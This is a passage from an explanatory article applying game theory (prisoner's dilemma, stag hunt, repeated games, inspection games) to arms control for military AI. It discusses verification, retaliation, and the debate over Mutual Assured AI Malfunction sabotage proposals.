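# Mechanism design and repeated games in arms control for military AI

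## What military AI arms control is, and how rules change a game

Military AI is artificial intelligence that armed forces use. It includes weapons that choose and strike targets on their own, software that proposes targets or plans to a commander, AI in the systems that control nuclear forces, and general-purpose models that a military adopts. In arms control, possible enemies agree to limit the development, deployment or use of a weapon. Governments have agreed to limit warships, missiles and nuclear warheads, but no treaty yet specifically limits military AI.

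Arms control has long faced the problem that each state can gain by arming, but all of them lose when everyone arms. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can describe this problem precisely. Mechanism design, a branch of game theory, starts from a desired outcome and looks for rules under which self-interested players will produce it.

### The systems and the agreements

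Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, define military AI as any AI system that a state's armed forces develop, operate or use. This includes a drone's targeting software and the American command network JADC2 (Joint All-Domain Command and Control), in which AI sorts incoming information for commanders, and which the Pentagon plans to connect to nuclear command. Diplomats use a narrower category. In 2024 the disarmament committee of the UN General Assembly approved a text on military AI that asked for states' views on areas other than lethal autonomous weapons, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. States discuss those weapons in a separate forum, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW).

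Limits on autonomy are hard to write because autonomy comes in degrees. The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, which the United States drafted for other governments to endorse, describes it as a spectrum. Restraints between enemies seem to need sharper lines. Schelling (2005) argued in *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, first printed in 1960, that unwritten limits survive when they rest on plain, all-or-nothing distinctions. Two enemies can both recognize a rule against any nuclear weapon far more easily than a rule against large ones. "No strike without a person's approval" has some of that plainness, unlike "only moderate autonomy."

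Agreements take different forms. A treaty binds its parties in law; New START, which capped American and Russian nuclear warheads until it expired in February 2026, was one. A norm is a shared expectation about conduct without legal force. The Political Declaration is an attempt to build one, listing what states "should" do, such as testing systems rigorously and keeping the ability to switch them off. A confidence-building measure, such as a hotline, a notification or an exchange of data, limits no weapons. Fujimoto and Benz describe its purpose as reducing risk through openness and cooperation. A single text can combine these forms. The Declaration also commits its endorsers to publish information on how they carry it out, which is a confidence-building measure. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reported that the CCW's members agreed in November 2026 to spend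 two years drawing up an instrument on autonomous weapons, but left open whether it would be legally binding.

### Two states and one weapon

Suppose two rival states can each field autonomous strike drones. Each is a player with two possible moves, restrain or deploy. A payoff is a number for how well a state does in an outcome, counting money, safety and prestige. If both restrain, each gets 3 (C). If both deploy, neither gains an advantage, both pay for the drones, and accidents become more likely, so each gets 1 (R, for race). If only one deploys, it gets 5 (T, for temptation) and the other gets 0 (S).

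If its rival restrains, a state gets 5 by deploying and 3 by restraining. If its rival deploys, it gets 1 by deploying and 0 by restraining. Deploying is a dominant strategy, meaning that it is better whatever the rival does. The same is true for the rival, so both deploy and each gets 1. This pair of moves is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither state can do better by changing only its own move. Going from 1 each to 3 each would be a Pareto improvement, a change that helps at least one party and hurts nobody, but neither state can bring it about alone. Any game in which T > C > R > S is a prisoner's dilemma.

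*GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, includes a case with the same ordering. A defense minister is considering a deal with a rival over drones that kill without human confirmation. If both sides accept limits, they stay roughly equal. If one races ahead while the other holds back, it gains a decisive edge in the air. If both race, the result is dangerous and expensive.

Governments reasoned this way long before game theory existed. In 1903 a British army memorandum considered building a railway toward Seistan, on the Persian frontier, where Russia might also build. If Britain alone built, it gained a defensive advantage; if Russia alone built, Russia gained an offensive one; if both built, the railways offset each other and the money was wasted. The memorandum recommended building. It never mentioned the case in which neither country built, which is where arms control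 begins. Jervis (1978) argues in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* that this omission strongly biased the analysis.

### Adding inspections and a penalty

Now suppose the two states sign an agreement with inspections, which lower each state's payoff by 0.5. Inspectors catch a violator half the time, and a violator they catch loses 5. A state that cheats on a complying rival still gets 5, but it loses 0.5 to inspections and an average of 2.5 to the penalty, which leaves it with 2. If it complied, it would get 3 minus 0.5, or 2.5.

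| This state | Its rival | Payoff | Without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| restrains | restrains | C | 3 | 2.5 |
| deploys | restrains | T | 5 | 2 |
| deploys | deploys | R | 1 | −2 |
| restrains | deploys | S | 0 | −0.5 |

Complying is now the dominant strategy because it beats cheating whatever the rival does. Even if the rival cheats, a state gets −0.5 by complying and −2 by cheating. Both states therefore comply, and each gets 2.5 instead of the 1 it got before.

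Two separate things had to hold for this to work. The participation condition is that each state does at least as well inside the agreement as outside it. Outside, both race, so with inspections costing k the condition reads

C − k ≥ R, or here 2.5 ≥ 1.

The compliance condition is that each state does at least as well by keeping the agreement as by cheating. With a probability p of catching a violator and a loss L for being caught, it reads

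C − k ≥ T − k − pL, which reduces to pL ≥ T − C, or here 2.5 ≥ 2.

The cost of inspection doesn't affect whether a member state complies, because a state bears that cost even if it cheats. It affects only whether a state wants to join, and in the example it could rise to 2 before a state would do better not to join. The agreement has less room for a drop in the inspectors' chance of catching a violator. If that chance fell from 0.5 to below 0.4, each state would gain by cheating on a rival that complied, and joint restraint would no longer be an equilibrium. Below 0.2, deploying would again be the better move whatever the rival did, so both states would deploy.

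In practice the two conditions conflict, because a better chance of catching cheats usually costs more. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) analyzes this tradeoff for a pause in frontier AI development between two countries, with payoffs in the same order as here. The pause can hold if each country can monitor its rival closely enough to make a secret advance unattractive without spending more than the pause is worth to it. Even then, mutual racing is also an equilibrium, so the countries may still fail to reach a workable agreement.

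In the bare game, only the order of the payoffs matters, so any T above C leads to the same result. Once the game includes chance and penalties, the sizes of the payoffs matter too, and no one has measured how much a government values a drone fleet relative to peace.

### Who imposes the loss

The result in that example depends entirely on the penalty of 5, but the example doesn't explain where the penalty comes from. A court would impose it on citizens, but Jervis points out that no authority can make and enforce law between states. A policy of cooperation that would reward everyone if others cooperated may therefore bring disaster if they do not.

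If the agreement keeps inspections but drops the penalty, each side does better by cheating, whatever its rival does. Against a rival that complies, cheating yields 4.5 and complying yields 2.5. Against a rival that cheats, cheating yields 0.5 and complying yields −0.5. Both sides therefore deploy, and each ends with 0.5, less than the 1 it had before the agreement, because the inspections lower both payoffs without deterring cheating.

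Schelling, an economist then at Harvard, thought the consequence could come from the parties themselves. In his view, the main sanction behind an arms control agreement is the expectation that each side will abstain only if the other does. There was evidence for this in 1960, when the United States and the Soviet Union had both stopped testing nuclear weapons without a signed document or a right to inspect, presumably because each expected the other to resume if it did. The Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961. Economists call such an agreement self-enforcing. In the numerical example, a violator whose rival gives up on the deal gets 1 instead of 2.5 in every later period. It loses 1.5 each time, so it takes more than three periods of renewed racing for the losses to add up to 5. It takes longer if the state has a low discount factor, the number between 0 and 1 that gives the value today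 of a payoff of 1 received one period later.

Other proposals rely on harsher sanctions. Fujimoto and Benz classify Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a 2025 scheme by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, as arms control. Under this scheme, rivals would sabotage any state that made a bid for AI dominance. It fits poorly with a definition based on agreed restraint, but it supplies the missing penalty, which rivals would impose by force.

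A more basic objection is that no penalty may be big enough. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), on the race to build AI far beyond human ability, argues that no realistic commitment between states can change the order of the payoffs when survival is at stake. The compliance condition shows why this worry is serious, since if T rises from 5 to 50 and the chance of detection stays at one half, the loss needed to deter a breakout rises from 4 to 94. Rules would have to threaten nearly everything to deter a side that could win everything by cheating, but more modest rules have a chance of working when the gain is a better drone fleet for a few years.

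### When restraint is each side's first choice

The game so far assumes that a state would rather break out alone than share restraint. Suppose instead that a lead in drones brings a state little it can use, so T is 2. Restraining is now the best answer to a rival that restrains (3 against 2), and deploying is still the best answer to one that deploys (1 against 0). This is an assurance game, with two Nash equilibria, joint restraint and a joint race. Both states do better under joint restraint, but each will choose it only if it is confident enough that the other will too. The game's older name, the stag hunt, comes from Rousseau's hunters, who eat well if all of them hold their posts around a stag and go hungry if one runs off after a rabbit. Rules in this game need only let each side see that the other is holding back, without punishing anyone.

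The two games are easy to confuse. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) attributes to Jervis a situation in which each state has reason to arm whatever the others do. Jervis opens instead with the stag hunt, in which every state's first choice is joint disarmament and fear alone can prevent it. This fear is hard to calm because many of the things a state does to make itself safer make others less safe, a problem John Herz named the security dilemma in 1950. Britain needed a navy to protect its shipping, but the same navy could raid other states' coasts and cut off their colonies.

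The remedies that Jervis listed apply to both games. They raise C or S, lower T or R, or make each side more confident that the other will cooperate. Jervis put most weight on S, the payoff for holding back while the other side arms. A state that can survive being cheated can wait to see what its rival does before responding, so it need not arm at the first ambiguous sign. But if lowering R makes a joint race worse than being the only one to hold back, the game becomes Chicken, in which each side tries to frighten the other into giving way.

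Researchers disagree about which game describes AI. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) assigns a payoff of 5 to joint restraint and 3 to racing alone, because it holds that racing toward very powerful AI endangers even the winner. *The Manhattan Trap* reaches the same ordering. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) favors the prisoner's dilemma because states care about relative strength. It defines a state's security as its own capability minus ψ times its rival's, where ψ measures how much the rival's strength hurts. A state therefore always gains by getting stronger, but a race that strengthens both sides equally leaves them worse off only if ψ is above 1. Otherwise, the harm has to come from the dangers of hurried development, which the formula leaves out. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how soon, and how surely, those dangers would harm the winner.

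The right model probably varies with the weapon system. A strike drone that needs no human approval threatens mainly the enemy, so the prisoner's dilemma looks like a good fit. An AI that could misread a radar screen and recommend a nuclear launch endangers the country that installed it, so being the only country with such a system may be worth less than joint restraint.

### Where the idea came from, and what can test it

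The idea that enemies might cooperate on their own weapons was strange when Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin published *Strategy and Arms Control* in 1961. They wrote that arms control should help avoid a war that neither side wants, cut the costs and risks of the arms competition, and limit the violence if war comes anyway, as Michael Krepon quotes in Arms Control Wonk's *Heroes of Arms Control* (2019). They did not list reducing weapons as an aim, and they allowed that an agreement might call for more of some kinds. Decades later, Jervis's *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War* called the book's central claim, that hostile states almost always share some interests even in military policy, the fundamental postulate of the field. In the terms used here, C is above R for both states.

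*The Purposes of Arms Control* distinguishes agreements that aim at disarmament or stability from those that aim at advantage, in which a state signs to constrain a rival. The United States and Britain did this between the world wars, when they limited Japan's navy to six-tenths the strength of each of theirs.

A model can show which rules would work if the payoffs were known, but not what the payoffs are. *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation* (1983) went further, arguing that the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt are both usually inadequate models of world politics and that the enforcement of agreements needed better ones. Historical cases involve real stakes, but there are few of them, and governments tend to sign agreements they already expect to keep. Experiments can vary one rule at a time, but the players are volunteers or AI models and lose little when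 a deal collapses. Technical tests can help estimate p, the chance of catching a violator, and k, the cost of inspection, but not whether a state wants to catch violators or to be caught. Negotiations show what governments will sign, though much of the bargaining is hard to distinguish from conviction.

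## Models of restraint enforced by retaliation

The simplest penalty that rivals can impose for a breach is to resume arming. Suppose the two states in the drone example face the same choice every year, with no known last year. Each holds back until either one deploys, and then both deploy every year after that. Game theorists call this strategy a grim trigger.

### How patient a state must be

A state that keeps the agreement gets C every year. A state that breaks out gets T once and R in every later year. Let δ stand for the discount factor. A payoff of 1 every year, starting now, is worth 1 + δ + δ² and so on, which adds up to 1/(1 − δ). Restraint therefore pays if

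C/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δR/(1 − δ), which reduces to δ ≥ (T − C)/(T − R).

With the drone payoffs, the threshold is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or 0.5. A state keeps the agreement if it values next year's payoff at least half as much as this year's. The threat is believable because racing is already an equilibrium of the one-year game. The payoff S doesn't appear in the condition, but it matters earlier, when a state decides whether to risk the first year of restraint.

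The discount factor reflects both a government's patience and the chance that the agreement will still matter next year, so a threshold of one half is harder to meet than it would be if only patience counted. If a government values next year's payoff at 95 percent of this year's, and sees one chance in ten that the rivalry will have ended or changed beyond recognition by then, its discount factor is 0.95 × 0.9, or 0.855.

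The formula also assumes that the rival replies after a single year. If a breakout stays hidden for L years, the violator gets T in each of them and R only afterwards, and the condition becomes

δ^L ≥ (T − C)/(T − R).

A payoff that arrives at the same time as the rival's reply must still be worth half as much as the same payoff today.

| Years before the rival replies | Lowest discount factor that sustains restraint |
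|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.84 |
| 8 | 0.92 |

The government with a discount factor of 0.855 would keep an agreement if a breach took four years to expose, but break it if exposure took five. This dependence on detection time is a problem for military AI, because a software update that removes the human approval step from a drone changes nothing a satellite can photograph. The lag also includes the time a rival needs to decide on a response and build it. Gan's model of an AI pause includes a related condition on whether the threatened response is credible.

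### The folk theorem

The folk theorem got its name because game theorists knew that repetition could support cooperation before anyone published a full proof. James Friedman proved in 1971 that sufficiently patient players can sustain any outcome that gives each of them more than the one-shot equilibrium does. In 1986 Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin extended this to outcomes that give each player more than the lowest payoff its opponents could hold it to, with a technical condition for three or more players. In the drone game these two minimums are the same, because a state that deploys always gets at least 1. The extension matters when rivals can punish each other with something worse than an arms race. Punishing may also hurt the punisher, so players must do even worse if they fail to punish.

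The theorem shows that restraint is possible but doesn't predict it, because permanent racing is also an equilibrium, however patient the states are. Lopsided arrangements can be equilibria too. Suppose state A deploys every fourth year while state B never does. If both are very patient, A averages 3.5 a year and B averages 2.25, which is less than A gets but more than the 1 B would get from a race. A could therefore hold B to the arrangement by threatening to race. Which of these outcomes two governments reach depends on what each expects of the other, which the theorem doesn't determine. Laboratory experiments with repeated games are one way to study this.

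Retaliation would not sustain restraint if both states knew which year would be the last. Neither could punish a breach in that year, so both would deploy. Nothing they did the year before could then affect the last year, so they would deploy in the year before as well, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year. An agreement can still hold if the game might end, provided that neither state knows when.

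### False alarms and forgiveness

Those calculations assume that a state may detect a breach late but never detects one that didn't happen. Edward Green and Robert Porter dropped that assumption in 1984, in a model of a cartel whose members can see the market price but not each other's output. A low price can result from cheating or from weak demand. In their equilibrium, a price below a trigger level sets off a price war of fixed length, and then the cartel resumes. The firms fight these wars even though nobody has cheated, because cheating would go unpunished if they ignored low prices.

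The same can be worked out for drones. Let p be the chance that a real breach raises an alarm within the year, and q the chance that an innocent year raises one. After an alarm both states race for n years and then go back to restraint. With the drone payoffs, the agreement holds if

δ(1 − δ^n)(p − 2q) ≥ 1 − δ.

The term with n grows as the punishment gets longer. The factor p − 2q measures the quality of the evidence. In it, q counts twice because false alarms make an alarm less informative and also reduce the value of the agreement that a violator stands to lose.

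With a discount factor of 0.9 and a false alarm one year in ten, two years of racing are enough to deter a breach if inspectors catch every real one. Each state's payoff then averages about 2.7 a year instead of 3. Permanent racing would also deter a breach, but the first false alarm would end the agreement, on average after ten years, and the average payoff would drop to about 2.05. If inspectors catch only half of real breaches, the punishment has to last five years. If they catch fewer than about 31 percent, no length of punishment is enough.

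In Green and Porter's cartel model, all firms see the same price, so they all know when a punishment has been triggered. States don't share their intelligence, so one may deploy a system as punishment while the other, unaware of any alarm, takes the deployment for an unprovoked breach. False alarms are therefore more dangerous between armies than between cartel members.

The punishment must also be one that the two states would not agree to cancel. After a breach, both would gain by returning at once to mutual restraint, which gives them 3 each, and a state that expects its rival to accept such an offer has little reason to comply in the first place. One remedy is a punishment that benefits the victim. The violator restrains for a year while the victim deploys, so the victim gets 5 and has no reason to forgive early. The violator gets 0 instead of 3, and this loss outweighs the one-year gain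 of 2 from cheating if the discount factor is at least two thirds. The violator accepts the punishment because refusing would only prolong it. A great power caught in a breakout would probably find it very hard to justify a year of accepted inferiority to its public.

When many states are involved, at least one must also be willing to punish a cheat. The political scientists Robert Axelrod and Robert Keohane argued in 1985 that members of a large group may be unable to identify the cheat or to retaliate against it alone, and may each prefer to leave the punishing to others. Arming is a poorly targeted punishment because it also threatens states that complied. If one of ten states fields autonomous drones and the other nine respond in kind, each of the nine threatens eight states that kept their word. Axelrod and Keohane listed conditions that make the future matter more in present choices,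 including reliable information, quick feedback, and stakes that stay about the same from one round to the next, a condition that advanced AI may violate.

### A lead that ends the game

Retaliation deters only if the victim can still retaliate. Suppose that a breakout has a chance w of producing a lead so large that the rival can never answer it, and that the winner then keeps its payoff of 5 forever. The condition for restraint becomes

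(1 − w)δ^L ≥ 0.5.

Once w passes one half, no amount of patience sustains restraint. That threshold assumes winning is worth 5 a year, which is modest for dominance. If winning were worth 20 a year, even an almost perfectly patient state would break out once w reached about one in ten. An essay from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, applies this reasoning to AI that matches or exceeds human ability. Everyone bears the risk of catastrophe, but only the winner gets the prize, so a state that believes it will certainly lose if it holds back will accept the risk and race.

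*The Manhattan Trap* argues for cooperation, but one of its examples shows how strong the incentive to build a superintelligence, an AI far better than people at nearly every cognitive task, can be. In the example, the American government believes that if it builds one, it has a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. It also believes that if it holds back, there is a 20 percent chance that China will build one, which it considers just as bad as losing control. A government that cares only about its own survival would then build it.

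The objection depends on w, which differs enormously between systems. The same paper argues that an AI lead is decisive only if capabilities jump quickly, since rivals can otherwise keep up or interfere, and only if it defeats nuclear retaliation. Michael Mazarr, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, doubts that capabilities will jump quickly. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he expects advanced AI to arrive in many small steps, at different times in different fields, with many benefits taking years to become usable. Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy doubts that an early superintelligence could defeat nuclear retaliation. He argues in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that a state can isolate its nuclear command systems from outside networks, and that an attempt to disable its missiles might leave dozens of warheads able to launch.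 The ordinary repeated game applies to a better targeting program or drone fleet, because w is close to zero. Nobody knows the value of w for superintelligence, and a state could act on a mistaken estimate.

### A race with a shared danger

A different answer to the objection drops the assumption that the winner is safe. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that develop AI. At every moment each firm chooses a speed from zero (a pause) to one (a flat-out race), and its capability is the sum of its past speeds. A safety threshold, which represents progress in safety research and institutions, rises at a fixed speed g between zero and one. There is no risk of disaster while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. When that firm is above it, a disaster that ends both firms' profits forever can strike at any time, and the risk never falls as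 the gap widens. Until a disaster strikes, a firm's profit rises with its own capability at a rate α and falls with its rival's capability at a smaller rate β.

The firms can either race or advance together along the threshold, which is called pacing. The outcome depends on how dangerous a race is, as measured by the effective hazard. This is the constant rate of disaster that would make racing from the threshold worth the same as it is under the real, changing risk. The right-hand column below uses one set of values from the paper (α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5).

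| Effective hazard | Equilibria | With the example values |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Only racing | Below 0.5 |
| Between the two cutoffs | Racing and pacing | 0.5 to 1 |
| Above (1 − g)α | Only pacing | Above 1 |

The lower cutoff comes from what a firm can secure on its own. A firm that races while its rival paces sets the frontier, so it faces the same danger as in a joint race and earns at least as much. If both firms would earn more from a joint race than from joint pacing, no threat can hold either back. In the drone game's notation, C is then below R, and there is no restraint to enforce.

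In the middle region both firms prefer pacing, but neither can achieve it alone. A firm that slows down while its rival is committed to racing gains a short period of safety and gives up its lead. In one of the paper's examples, with a hazard of 0.9, a leader that does this gets 0.3396 for each unit of its starting profit, compared with 0.3448 from racing at once. Above the upper cutoff, the danger is great enough that a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.

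The Lowy Institute's argument is correct about the racing equilibrium. When a firm's rival is certain to race, the firm's own restraint barely changes the danger, so it makes sense for the firm to treat the danger as fixed. But this doesn't show that racing is the only equilibrium, because a firm that expects its rival to pace creates the danger itself if it races.

In the middle region, joint pacing can be sustained by a grim trigger, under which both firms pace until either departs and then race forever. Fudenberg and Koh prove that, as long as the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff, this works exactly when joint pacing is worth at least as much as joint racing to both firms, now and at every later point. T does not appear in this condition because a firm can't jump ahead instantly and its rival sees it speed up at once. Likewise, if L is zero in the drone formula, δ^L is 1 and its condition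 holds whenever C is above R.

That changes when firms can hide their AI systems. In the paper's last model, each firm keeps a system internal for a time L before releasing it, and its rival can see the system only after release. A firm that secretly races during that time builds a lead of L(1 − g), which its rival can't erase by racing later. Pacing still fails when the hazard is below the lower cutoff, and it survives any lag when the hazard is above the upper one. Between the cutoffs, if the hazard always stays below the upper one, pacing survives only up to a maximum lag. With the values above, plus a discount rate of 3 and a constant hazard, that maximum is about 0.61 units of time at a hazard of 0.9 and 0.09 at a hazard of 0.6. These units don't correspond to calendar time, but the comparison shows that firms that fear a race less need to learn about each other's secret work sooner.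 Joint racing remains an equilibrium at every lag.

Faster information doesn't always help, however. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms whose only decision is when to stop for good, and each firm learns of its rival's stop only after a random delay. If the delay tends to be long enough, a firm that stops can't expect its rival to follow in time, and racing until disaster becomes an equilibrium. In one version, each firm also suspects that its rival may be a type that never stops. With low trust, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With moderate trust, quicker detection can at first make things worse, because it makes waiting for the other firm to stop first less risky, and only very quick detection restores an early stop.

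These models answer the decisive-lead objection only where racing endangers the racer. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, a lead raises a firm's profit but never removes its rival, so the model cannot represent a victory that is both total and safe. The model also assumes that both firms know the hazard, whereas governments disagree about it. The paper models profit-maximizing firms and suggests in a footnote that the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. A government would presumably count the deaths in a disaster as well as the lost income, and the paper notes that counting social losses makes pacing easier to support. But a government can keep a military system secret for much longer than a firm can keep a product it needs to sell. For autonomous drones, which threaten mainly the enemy, the shared hazard is small and restraint has to depend on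 ordinary retaliation.

### Sanctions and sabotage

Resuming the arms race punishes a state that is already ahead only mildly and slowly. Sanctions add to that punishment and can target the violator alone. If they lower the violator's payoff by a further F a year during the renewed race, the condition becomes δ^L ≥ (T − C)/(T − R + F). With a four-year lag and F equal to 2, the required discount factor falls from 0.84 to 0.76. Sanctions also hurt the countries that impose them, which brings back the problem of who volunteers to punish, and they do not shorten the lag. The United States already restricts chip exports to China, so it has used part of this threat before any agreement exists.

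Sabotage, as in the Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) scheme of Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), is meant to stop the breakout itself. The attacks escalate from covert tampering with training runs to open cyberattacks, strikes on data centers and, finally, wider hostilities. The paper presents this both as what states will do by default and as something they should make more orderly, for example by agreeing on which projects would provoke an attack and by accepting inspections. In the formula for a decisive lead, sabotage mainly lowers w, the chance that a breakout wins outright. If it worked, it would restore the future interaction on which the threat of retaliation depends.

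Mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) invites comparison with mutual assured destruction, in which each side could still retaliate after a nuclear first strike. Peter Wildeford, a forecaster who writes on AI policy, rejects the comparison. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* and in joint work with Delaney, he doubted that MAIM could match nuclear deterrence on the reliability of retaliation or on identifying the attacker. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, replied that neither is needed. They argued that MAIM is preemption, closer to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program than to a nuclear second strike, and that a government that expects sabotage has reason to hold back whether or not it could prove who was responsible. Their reply answers the attribution objection fairly well, but they also concede that the scheme rests on striking first.

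### Seeing a breakout, and stopping it

A state that plans to strike first must know when to do it, and *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), published in AI Frontiers, the magazine Hendrycks edits, doubts that it would know. Intelligence agencies can count chips and data centers, but progress also comes from better algorithms. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with a strong model built at much lower cost than its American rivals. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for the start of a breakout, and attack. Or it might miss a new model design altogether. Spying closely enough to avoid these errors would also let each side steal the other's work, which would speed up the race. This is the p and q problem again, but here a false alarm could lead to a missile strike.

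Timing the attack is also difficult. The clearest trigger Hendrycks has offered is a large fleet of AIs doing AI research without people. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that favors halting the development of superintelligence, considers this too late. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) argues that such a process might move too fast for any response, and that a rival could approach the threshold in steps too small to justify an attack. It also argues that the plan is circular, because states are supposed to win inspections by threatening sabotage but need the inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

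Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections give months or years between automated research and superintelligence, which is enough time to act. They also argue that a vague line can deter. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on the country's infrastructure without specifying how destructive, and nobody has brought down the power grid. The example supports their argument less than it seems to, because a blackout would be obvious to everyone, while a lab's decision to hand its research to its own AIs would not.

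Even a well-timed attack may not accomplish much. MIRI points out that a lab can restore a saved copy if someone corrupts its training run, and that the Stuxnet computer worm probably damaged only about 11 percent of the Iranian centrifuges it could have reached. In the strategy exercises the MIRI author had seen, sabotage slowed AI projects but never halted one. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr of RAND had earlier raised a similar doubt in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025). As Mazarr restates it, neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons.

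TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* reports that Iranian missiles have already hit Amazon data centers and knocked American military capabilities offline. The article also describes a report by Jacob Stokes, a former Obama administration official, that lists sabotage and cyberattacks as American options if China is about to reach human-level AI first, with missiles and bombs as the last and most dangerous. Iran's strikes show that data centers are vulnerable, but they are much weaker evidence about whether a government would attack them on the soil of a nuclear power.

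The RAND critics also doubted that sabotage would be a penalty at all. A state that stops its project under threat loses the project, and a state that carries on and suffers an attack also loses it, so it may as well carry on. With the drone payoffs, if sabotage only restored the old balance, a violator would get 5 until the attack and 3 afterwards, which is better than the 3 a year it gets by complying. To deter, the attack has to leave the violator worse off than if it had never tried. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that a determined racer would have to spend heavily on hardening its data centers, which would slow it down, and that its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions and justify stronger measures. The spending and delay would penalize the racer, but the stronger measures would be steps toward war. MIRI concludes that a threat strong enough to outweigh world dominance would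 have to include such measures.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) observes that attackers could sabotage the development of dangerous AI systems fairly easily if it requires very large training runs. Hendrycks and Khoja rely on this, since today's largest data centers cost billions of dollars and give off too much heat to hide underground easily. MIRI would move the trigger for sabotage earlier, to the making of advanced chips or their concentration in data centers, which outsiders can monitor more easily. This would sacrifice some of AI's benefits by holding back harmless systems along with dangerous ones. It still wouldn't reach most of the AI that armies field, because a program small enough to run on a drone has no data center to strike.

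Delaney estimates a 70 percent chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless, a 60 percent chance that it would then attack AI projects seriously enough to delay them by at least six months, and a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down. Multiplied together, these give about 25 percent for the whole chain. The estimates are one analyst's guesses, and Delaney notes that the steps aren't fully independent, since China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to escalate. Even if the standoff did emerge, whether it lasted for years would depend on whether each side could verify that the other wasn't preparing a secret breakout.

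RAND's work has since moved toward protecting AI projects instead of threatening them. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI programs, while they disperse and harden their systems and improve their intelligence on each other. On this view, the nuclear peace came from making a first strike futile, and MAIM would make first strikes a policy. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also want a more resilient American AI sector, and they reject limits on the pace of AI progress. In the drone game, this resilience raises S, the remedy Jervis emphasized most, but it also weakens sabotage as a punishment, because rivals can't stop a project whose data centers are hardened. Delaney recommends that those who prefer MAIM to an American race put data centers in remote places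 and forgo the highest level of cybersecurity, and that those who prefer the race harden them now.

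## Models of inspection and the price of deterring a secret breakout

Renewed racing, sanctions and sabotage deter a breakout only if the victim learns of it in time. The models of retaliation took the chance and speed of detection as given, but a state chooses how hard to look, and looking costs money. A rival tempted to cheat will consider how likely it is that anyone is looking. An inspection game models the state's choice of how hard to look together with the rival's choice of whether to cheat. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) describes the purpose of such a game as finding the best inspection scheme, ideally one that leads the inspected party to comply.

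### A single inspection

Suppose a treaty bans a kind of drone software, and state A must decide whether to inspect a base in state B. Inspecting lowers A's payoff by 0.5 and exposes any violation. B gains 2 from a violation that A misses and loses 6 from one that A finds. A loses 10 from a violation it misses. Each cell below gives A's payoff first and B's second.

| | B complies | B violates |
|---|---|---|
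| A inspects | −0.5, 0 | −0.5, −6 |
| A does not inspect | 0, 0 | −10, 2 |

No pair of fixed choices is stable. If B always complied, A would stop inspecting to save the 0.5, and B would then violate. If B always violated, A would always inspect, and B would go back to complying. In the only Nash equilibrium, both states choose at random, each with odds that leave the other indifferent between its two options.

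Let x be the chance that A inspects. B gets 0 by complying and 2(1 − x) − 6x, or 2 − 8x, by violating, and these are equal when x is 0.25. Let y be the chance that B violates. A loses 0.5 if it inspects and an average of 10y if it doesn't, and these are equal when y is 0.05. A therefore inspects 25 percent of the time, and B violates 5 percent of the time. Governments rarely decide at random whether to break a treaty, so the 5 percent is easier to read as A's estimate of the chance that B is cheating.

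Now suppose that diplomats triple B's loss from 6 to 18. B's payoff from violating becomes 2 − 20x, so A inspects only 10 percent of the time. B still violates 5 percent of the time, because that rate depends only on A's costs. A's average payoff also stays at −0.5, because its savings on inspections exactly offset its losses from missing more violations. Tsebelis (1990) made this argument about criminals and the police in *Penalty has no Impact on Crime*. Cheaper inspections would reduce violations. If an inspection cost 0.25, B would violate only 2.5 percent of the time.

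When inspections are unreliable, A has to inspect more often and B violates more often. If an inspection finds a violation only half the time, A has to inspect half the time to keep B indifferent, and B violates 10 percent of the time. If it finds fewer than one violation in four, B gains by violating even when A inspects constantly. When a treaty uses several kinds of check, its overall chance of catching a violation is roughly that of its weakest check, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), because a violator will pick the route where detection is least likely.

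Some later work disputes the result about penalties. Pradiptyo (2007), in *Does Punishment Matter?*, rebuilt the game with payoffs drawn from empirical studies of crime and found that the severity of punishment can affect offending. Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025), in *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*, replaced the two rational players with groups of citizens and inspectors who copy whoever is doing better. In small groups, chance eventually eliminates one kind of behavior, and a heavy penalty makes crime more likely to disappear. A penalty barely larger than the gain from crime also works well, while intermediate penalties work worst. These findings matter more for policing than for treaties, because a treaty between two governments doesn't involve large groups of people copying one another.

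### Announcing the inspection rate

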